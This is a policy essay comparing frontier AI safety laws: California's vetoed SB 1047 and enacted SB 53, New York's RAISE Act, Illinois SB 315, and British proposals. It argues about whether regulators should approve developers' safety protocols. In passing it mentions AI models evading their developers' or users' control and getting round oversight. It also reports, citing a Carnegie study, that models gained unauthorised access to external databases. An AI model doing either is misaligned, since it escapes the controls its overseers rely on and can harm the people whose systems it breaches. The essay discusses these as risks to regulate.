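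OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and called for federal regulation. In a letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also predicted less innovation and investment. Nobody can test these forecasts because the bill never took effect, and opponents could make them about almost any state AI law.

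The Chamber of Commerce complained more specifically that developers who let anyone download their models might be held responsible for uses they could not control. Legislators partly addressed this. The duty to shut models down covered only copies that the developer controlled, and people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning did not count as developers. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which is difficult once other people have the weights.

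### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's thresholds. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He described the bill's coverage accurately. The agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum. If computing power became cheaper, even a model above 10²⁶ operations could have cost too little to be covered.

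Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This objection is less convincing for the harms that the bill targeted. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot, so its setting is a poor guide to that risk. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and a framework that could keep pace with the technology. The bill was more adaptable than this suggests, because developers could rewrite their protocols at any time, although its dollar amounts were fixed.

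Senator Wiener's office responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom largely agreed, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors, and did not object to audits, lawsuits by the attorney general or holding companies to their own protocols. His veto is therefore weak evidence that enforceable protocols were politically impossible in California. It is not evidence about prior approval, because the bill never proposed it.

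## British plans for binding rules on frontier AI

British ministers have promised binding rules for frontier developers since 2024, but by early December 2026 they had not introduced a dedicated bill. Ministers, MPs and researchers had proposed compulsory testing, incident reporting, outside verification, powers to halt a model and a new regulator. Most of these proposals would give the state more information about AI models or let it act in an emergency, but few would require an official to decide whether a developer's protocol is good enough.

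### Labour's promise and Peter Kyle's testing law

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won in July, and that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. The promise is so brief that it could fit almost any regime, from compulsory publication to model licences.

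Frontier developers had voluntarily agreed to let a government body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), test their models before release. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would make these agreements legally binding and make the institute, which was part of his department, independent of ministers.

Binding agreements would have stopped a company from withdrawing its cooperation when it disliked the results. But neither compulsory tests nor an independent institute gives a regulator the power to block a release. The imaginary executives whose model keeps failing its safeguard tests would have had to let AISI test it too, and AISI might well have extracted the same dangerous answers. Unless the bill had added a power to block releases, the executives could still have released the model the following week.

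Kyle could instead have started from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies had also agreed to publish safety protocols and keep to them. A law making those promises binding would have created a publication regime much like the one California adopted a year later.

### The missing AI bill

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. It did carry over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Three weeks later, a member of the House of Lords complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate (2026). The peer attributed the hesitation partly to fear of impeding growth and partly to AI being developed by private companies, whereas governments developed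 early nuclear technology.

MPs and peers outside the government can introduce their own bills, though these rarely become law without ministers' support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025. It would have created an AI Authority to accredit independent auditors, and required businesses that develop or use AI to let those auditors examine their processes. The Authority's role would not have included approving safety protocols.

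In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI systems. A regulator built for those problems would need different staff from one that had to judge safeguards against biological weapons.

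### The October measures

After Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, he dissolved the department that Kyle had run. Responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and responsibility for cybersecurity to the culture department, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Some experts worried that the split would slow the cyber bill.

The new government announced its first package of AI safety measures on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would:

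- extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems
- explore changes to the cyber bill and related rules to cover AI risks, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight
- look at how companies could identify and report serious incidents and near misses
- prepare for emergencies involving AI agents
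- support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems

None of these measures involved approving protocols. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The rule is sensible, but it leaves each developer to decide what counts as adequate control.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the same day, Narayan (2026) also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalled the first factory inspectors. Early laws protecting child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan took this as a reason to build expert public institutions and praised AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts. Braithwaite had started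 from the same shortage of inspectors and concluded that the state should also use companies' own inspectors.

### The AI clause in the cyber bill

On 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation (rules they make under powers in an Act).

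In the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. The powers would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers.

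The two accounts are compatible, because a government that wants to investigate incidents may well ask for wide powers of inspection. Smith opposed the clause and had reason to stress its breadth, so this reading is best treated as an upper limit on ministers' powers. How much of that power they would use depends on regulations they had not yet written.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause does not amount to approval of safety protocols, because an official who can order a developer to run a test cannot necessarily stop it from releasing a model that fails. The bill is also poorly suited to frontier risks, since it would cover developers based on who uses their models rather than what the models can do. The developer of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered if no essential service relied on the model.

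Smith also complained that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause and that regulation was already delaying access to new models. The article cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the British figure must reflect other rules or commercial choices. A British approval scheme could still cause further delays, because a company that disliked the terms could release its model elsewhere first.

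Other members tried to change how much power ministers would have under the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed removing a power to alter, by regulation, how Parliament scrutinises codes of practice, according to the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. The minister could do so without having read the developer's protocol.

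The bill was still before Parliament in early December. The Commons considered changes made in the Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill's general reporting rules would give companies 24 hours to notify officials of a qualifying incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. These reports would help officials respond to failures and perhaps spot weak protocols afterwards.

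### *Guardrails for growth*

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, went further than ministers had and opened an inquiry into AI security risks. It began taking evidence on 13 October, when former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

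The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The committee admired AISI's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' goodwill. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen "when public and company safety assessments differ". A regulator with the power to approve safety protocols would matter most in that last case.

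The committee identified ten gaps in British law and policy. Protocol approval would close only some of them.

| Gap | Would protocol approval close it? |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | No; a regulator would need these in order to judge a protocol |
| No legal power to get access to models | Only if access were a condition of approval |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly; a regulator would check the plan, but someone must still check the conduct |
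| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Yes, if protocols had to cover them |
| No safety evidence before release | Only if the protocol committed the developer to submitting it |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Possibly, though one rule for all companies would be simpler |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Partly, through the threat of withdrawing approval |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Yes, for developers within the regulator's reach |
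| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

The committee holds that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards should manage them. Google DeepMind's framework leaves both decisions to the company. Braithwaite would have let the company choose only the safeguards, subject to approval. If ministers chose the safeguards in detail, the government would be writing the standard.

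Setting the threshold would be hard in either case. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament could forbid any model that raises the probability of mass casualties by more than a stated amount, but nobody can yet measure that increase well. It could instead forbid "unreasonable" risk, as SB 1047 would have done, and leave the regulator to decide what that means.

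A developer would have to show before release that the particular model is safe enough, which is the purpose of a safety case. This would fill the gap in evidence about individual models. If developers only had to file the evidence, officials would learn that the imaginary executives' model had failed its tests but could not act on it. If an official had to be satisfied by the evidence before release, Britain would in effect be licensing models.

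Outsiders often have to trust a developer's account of its own test results. An independent verifier could establish whether the company ran the tests and reported them honestly. But like an audit of adherence, verification can show whether the risk is acceptable only if someone outside the company has defined acceptable risk. The committee also thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

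A power to stop would let the state overrule a company that disagreed with AISI, but only if officials acted in time. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, a late order might mean a few weeks of harm. A late order would achieve very little against an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because other people would already have copies. The committee warned that such models are difficult to control once released and listed irreversible release as a separate gap. Irreversibility is probably the best argument in the report for some form of consent before release.

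In its summary, however, the committee does not ask for protocol approval. It suggests that a combination of five approaches may be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047. Such a duty would give regulators or courts a reason to examine a weak protocol, but perhaps only after the developer had started using it.

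### Burnham's first answer

Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response was not due until January 2027. Burnham gave an informal one on 30 November, when senior MPs on the Liaison Committee questioned him. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four "guardrails" he proposed: humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and AI should serve the public good.

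*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of an exchange between Burnham and Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee. Byrne welcomed the principles, saying they echoed his committee's report, and asked whether the developers would go along with them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had themselves said intervention was needed, and suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies.

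The second guardrail matches the committee's call for incident reporting, and the third its call for verification. The first could imply a power to stop, but Burnham did not say who would step in or under what law. The guardrails also did not specify who should define acceptable risk. Burnham wanted them to be the basis of an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and AISI was to publish proposed international standards for discussion. At home, he promised to pass the cyber bill and offered companies AISI's help in evaluating their models, which they could still refuse.

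### GovAI's principles-based regulator

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), GovAI's study of British AI policy, had already recommended a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Under principles-based regulation, the state sets a general aim and the company works out how to achieve it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates partly in this way. One of its principles requires firms to act with due skill, care and diligence, and the FCA can fine a firm for failing to do so even if no detailed rule covers the case.

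For frontier AI, a principle might require developers to keep the risk of a mass-casualty attack acceptably low. The developer would then draft the protocol, with its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the regulator would judge whether it satisfied the principle. The regulator would need powers to demand the protocol and test results, order changes and punish developers that refuse. *From Principles to Rules* recommends a similar starting point, combined with close oversight and a rapid effort to build regulators' expertise, because general principles leave so much to judgment.

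Under a principles-based approach, an AI regulator could either approve every safety protocol in advance or wait until one looked weak and then object. In finance, a firm needs the FCA's permission before it opens for business, but it can generally revise its internal policies afterwards without asking.

This proposal comes closest to enforced self-regulation, because the developer would write the detailed rules and a public body would judge whether they are adequate. The business committee's measures might give the state more power over a release, but they are closer to licensing, because the government would decide on safeguards and there would be evidence about each model.

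Principles-based regulation does not make a company's own safety protocol legally binding. Under a general principle, a developer that skipped a promised test could try a version of Chrysler's failed defence, arguing that some other precaution had kept the risk low enough, and it might win. Parliament could close this gap by requiring approval of each protocol and making any breach of the approved text punishable. British law already offers a precedent, because operators of offshore oil and gas installations need a regulator to accept their safety cases. Parliament would also have to require the independent compliance group that Braithwaite wanted inside each company.

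Enforcement would remain difficult because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could bar a foreign developer from the British market, but it would have much less control over what that developer trained or released in its own country.

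## The case for publishing protocols and enforcing adherence to them

While British ministers were still consulting, three American states passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety protocol and follow it, but not to get an official's approval for it. Defenders of these laws, who need not think today's protocols are good enough, argue that legislators know too little to write better ones and that compulsory publication is the quickest way to learn. This is a good argument for publication as a first step but a weaker one for stopping there, because the laws don't penalize a developer whose protocol is weak as long as it follows it.

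### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), favoured public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and reporting of serious incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law and calls it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

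The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developor is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large developers need a protocol. The others must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties do not apply to them. A start-up that raised billions and trained a frontier model before its annual revenue passed $500 million would not need a protocol.

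A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

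The protocol, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the protocol
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards according to the test results
- reviewing the results and the adequacy of safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
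- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the protocol
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight

The developer must review the protocol at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The deadline runs from the change, so a developer could perhaps amend a clause, release a model under the new wording and publish the change a few weeks later. A court might reject that, since the developer must also publish the protocol it follows.

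When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full text for five years.

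A large developer violates the law if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
- fails to report an incident
- fails to follow its own protocol

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general does not have to show harm or an imminent threat, which the final version of SB 1047 would have required for its main penalties. A developer can therefore be penalized for skipping a promised test even if the model turns out to be harmless.

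The state still has to find out about the skipped test. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does at least protect safety staff who report violations by letting them sue a company that retaliates against them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

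### Where the law leaves the content to the developer

Most of the developer's freedom comes from the phrase "how the large frontier developer approaches". A developer must explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds itself. It could set one at a model that gives a novice modest help with a biological weapon, or at a model that lets a novice build the weapon with no other help, and either would satisfy the text. It must explain how it applies safeguards, but it doesn't have to show that they work to any particular standard. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, though it might be enough to say that it hires them when managers see a need.

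The clause on releasing models comes closest to setting a standard, because the developer has to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations". But the developer carries out the review and decides what is adequate.

The attorney general could sue a developer whose protocol left out one of the ten subjects, because the protocol would not be a "compliant document". The law gives the attorney general no comparable basis for arguing that a threshold is too high or a safeguard too weak. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. In its findings, the Legislature says that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but the findings create no duty to do so.

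### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the law closer to California's. They adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

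The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists California's ten subjects but requires the protocol to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A page of general principles would probably not meet that requirement, though the developer would still choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the costs. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the act sets no safety test for accepting it, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The office's power to make rules matters more, because it may consider further reporting and publication requirements,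 including a duty to send it each protocol. The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois went further on verification by becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Its governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. It also assesses internal controls,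 including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power. Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to make a similar check of a company's compliance group.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it operates as intended. But the developer decides what is intended. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. How subjective those determinations are depends on the protocol. An auditor can easily establish whether a promised four-week test took place, but will struggle to say whether a developer applied "appropriate" safeguards.

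| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol compulsory from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs one | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How the developer "approaches" the same ten |
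| Material changes | Published within 30 days, with a justification | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside check on adherence | None | None | Yearly audit |
| Who can sue over a broken protocol | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

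In Illinois, failing to have the audit done is a further violation.

### Collecting evidence before setting standards

The main argument for these laws is that requiring publication lets a government act early without committing to a view about which safeguards work, and makes companies produce the evidence that a stricter law would need. This argument responds to the "evidence dilemma", a term Bommasani and colleagues take from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary safeguards, but one that waits for proof may act too late, especially if capabilities improve suddenly.

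The California report shows how useful such evidence can be. It relied heavily on companies' own publications to explain what had changed since the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. State officials could hardly have discovered these things themselves. The companies disclosed them voluntarily, but SB 53 requires every large developer to summarise its results.

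More evidence had arrived by November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They expect more incidents of this kind, with worse consequences. This supports the view that legislators can learn a lot from a few years of observation. It also means the argument holds only for a limited time, because legislators who have the evidence can no longer cite its absence as a reason not to set standards.

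The two reports are not independent of each other. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, helped write the Carnegie one. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the Carnegie report has moved to OpenAI. Another of the Carnegie report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

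### Developers' expertise and public scrutiny

Both reports call their approach "trust but verify". Companies know most about their models, so they design the risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and others check their claims. Braithwaite also started from companies' superior knowledge, but concluded that an agency should approve their rules. Defenders of publication conclude, more cautiously, that officials who cannot yet tell a good safeguard test from a bad one should observe companies' practices before judging them.

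Bommasani and colleagues give two examples of why trusting companies is not enough. Tobacco companies campaigned to make the science on smoking look unsettled, even though their own research confirmed that it was harmful. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives. But people inside a company can know about a danger long before anyone outside can act on it, and compulsory publication could shorten the delay.

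Once protocols are public, outsiders can use them. A bank choosing between two models can compare the developers' answers on the same ten subjects. A rival can point out that a developer has dropped a test, and a journalist can ask why a model came out before its promised evaluation. If the developer has no good answer, the attorney general may have a case. Bommasani and colleagues also expect a developer with sound, published and independently verified practices to face less risk from lawsuits than one with suspect practices.

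Tobacco litigation eventually made the companies' evidence public, and the settlement required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But the companies settled in 1998, about four decades after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. Litigation that slow would offer little protection against a single incident that could cause mass casualties.

### The danger of fixing rules too early

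John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. In the months after the SB 1047 veto, for example, much of the progress in AI came from giving models more computing power while they worked on a problem. A rule that judged models only by the computing power used to train them would have missed much of this progress. SB 53 has the same weakness, because it uses training compute to decide which models it covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

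The history in the California report gives this argument mixed support. With the internet, the lasting damage came from doing too little about safety early. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small, trusted community, and the security flaws remained after millions of strangers had joined. In 1988, a graduate student's program compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day.

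The first American cigarette warning, in 1966, is an even closer parallel because it was a disclosure rule. Companies had lobbied for a single line on the packet instead of a stronger warning, and weaker federal regulation then overrode states that wanted to go further. A weak publication law could become entrenched in the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed extending it nationwide, quoting Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

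### A strict promise and a vague one

Suppose developers A and B each train a model that crosses its developer's threshold for biological risk. A's protocol promises that outside experts will attack the safeguards for four weeks before release, and that A will fix every serious weakness they find. B's protocol promises safeguards appropriate to the risk, as judged by its safety leadership. Both companies are in a hurry. A's outside experts work for three weeks instead of four, A's engineers fix what the experts found, and A releases the model. B's own staff test its safeguards for two days, the safety leadership judges them appropriate, and B releases its model.

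A's model is probably safer, but only A has broken the law. In each of the three states, once its protocol duties apply, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million from A for a first violation. An Illinois auditor who considered the missing week material would have to describe it in the audit report, while B could receive a clean report. If A also announced that it had followed its protocol, the announcement would probably be an illegal false statement.

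A's lawyers will now recommend wording more like B's. A precise clause makes a violation easier for the attorney general to prove, and the law doesn't reward A for writing one. The penalty alone might not persuade A's executives, since $1 million is only 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue at which the protocol rules apply to a developer. But a lawsuit over a broken safety promise would also bring embarrassing headlines, and B is much less likely to face such a lawsuit.

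The small penalty creates a dilemma for the law's defenders. If $1 million is too little to discourage companies from making strict promises, it is also too little to make them keep expensive ones. A week's head start may be worth far more than that to A. A larger penalty would give A more reason to keep this year's promise, but it would also make A less likely to make another next year.

### How defenders can reply

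The statutes somewhat limit how vague B's protocol can be. B cannot leave out thresholds or outside assessment, and a one-line promise would be risky in New York, which requires detail. California could also interpret SB 53 more strictly, since Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in protocols among the choices the state faces in implementing it. But a detailed protocol can still be weak. B could write ten pages about its two-day test and the meeting at which its safety leadership decides, without promising anything about the result.

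The disclosure rules put more pressure on B, although they leave its two-day test legal. B must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. The attorney general can sue if B makes two days of testing sound like a thorough evaluation, but B has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An honest summary may show readers how little testing B did, if it is specific and B has not redacted the revealing parts.

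Defenders then have to rely on reputation. A large customer with its own security team might prefer A, giving A a commercial reason to keep its strict clause. Most users will read neither protocol. The victims of a biological attack may never have bought anything from either company, so customers have less reason to demand protection against that risk than against faults that affect them directly. Bommasani and colleagues concede that "Transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even when the evidence was available. They also call for independent verification. An Illinois-style audit would help expose false claims, but B has not made any false claims.

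The best reply is that legislators can tighten the law after seeing what developers publish. If most protocols look like B's, that is evidence that the law should set a minimum, and A's protocol shows what a developer can reasonably offer. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 in this way, as a critical first step that should not be "the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

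New York is best placed to act quickly, because its office can make rules without a new statute. However, the act's express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, not the strength of safeguards. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the act, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. California's Department of Technology also makes yearly recommendations, but only about which models and developers the law covers.

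The states may not have time to do all of this. CSIS reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". If Congress made the current template that standard and barred states from going further, B's protocol could remain lawful until Congress changed the law.

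## The case for regulator approval of each developer's protocol

Under a publication regime, developer B can release its model after two days of testing because nobody outside B has to agree that two days is enough. A regulator with the power to approve protocols could have sent B's text back before B relied on it. The argument for giving a regulator that power has five premises:

- Developers know their own systems best, so they should draft the protocols.
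- Protocols that nobody reviews drift towards vagueness.
- A regulator can enforce only precise commitments, and review makes developers write them.
- A regulator that reads every protocol can raise the weakest to the level of the best.
- When harm would be irreversible, someone has to judge the safeguards before the activity starts.

Braithwaite claimed similar advantages for mines and drug companies. There is good evidence that AI developers' current protocols are vague, but much less evidence that a regulator's review would make them more specific.

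### Who should draft

*From Principles to Rules* gives several reasons to let developers choose their own safety practices. They employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other research institutions and can give staff unrestricted access to their models. They have also invented important safety methods. If the government prescribed which methods to use, developers would have less reason to invest in better ones.

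Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) disagrees. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules, but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents.

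Defenders of approval can reply that the first draft doesn't settle what the final text requires. *From Principles to Rules* assumes that judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying one. This is plausible for faults that are visible in the text. An official who couldn't design a test of biological safeguards can still notice that B's test lasts two days and A's lasts four weeks. The same official is less likely to notice that a test is missing if no developer has proposed it. It is therefore safe for developers to write the drafts only if the regulator knows enough to ask for what they leave out.

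### Vague promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' protocols against 65 weighted criteria. They found commitments so vague that readers could not easily predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate or tell whether it had kept its word. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, gives the example of Meta's framework, which rated a model as high risk if it gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe and as critical if it would "uniquely enable" one. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model met either description.

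The scores that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 are evidence that the protocols are vague. They can't show whether developers write more vaguely once a broken promise carries a penalty, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Some of the vagueness may also reflect honest uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes the variation among protocols to the early stage of the field.

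The argument that protocols will drift toward vaguer wording rests mainly on incentives, because one developer's lawyers now have a reason to copy another's wording. Researchers could test this by scoring each new version of the published protocols for precision. If the protocols became more precise under SB 53, the case for approval would be considerably weaker.

### What review adds to enforcement

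A regulator can enforce general duties as well as precise commitments, and courts often decide cases about reasonable care. But a general duty takes longer to enforce, and the result is harder to predict. Precision matters most when a regulator needs a quick answer, for example because a developer plans to release its model the following week.

Review also changes the advice A's lawyers give. If a regulator refuses vague wording from everyone, A can no longer protect itself by copying B's wording, and B loses its advantage. This is probably the best argument for requiring approval rather than just publication, because larger fines only make vague wording more attractive.

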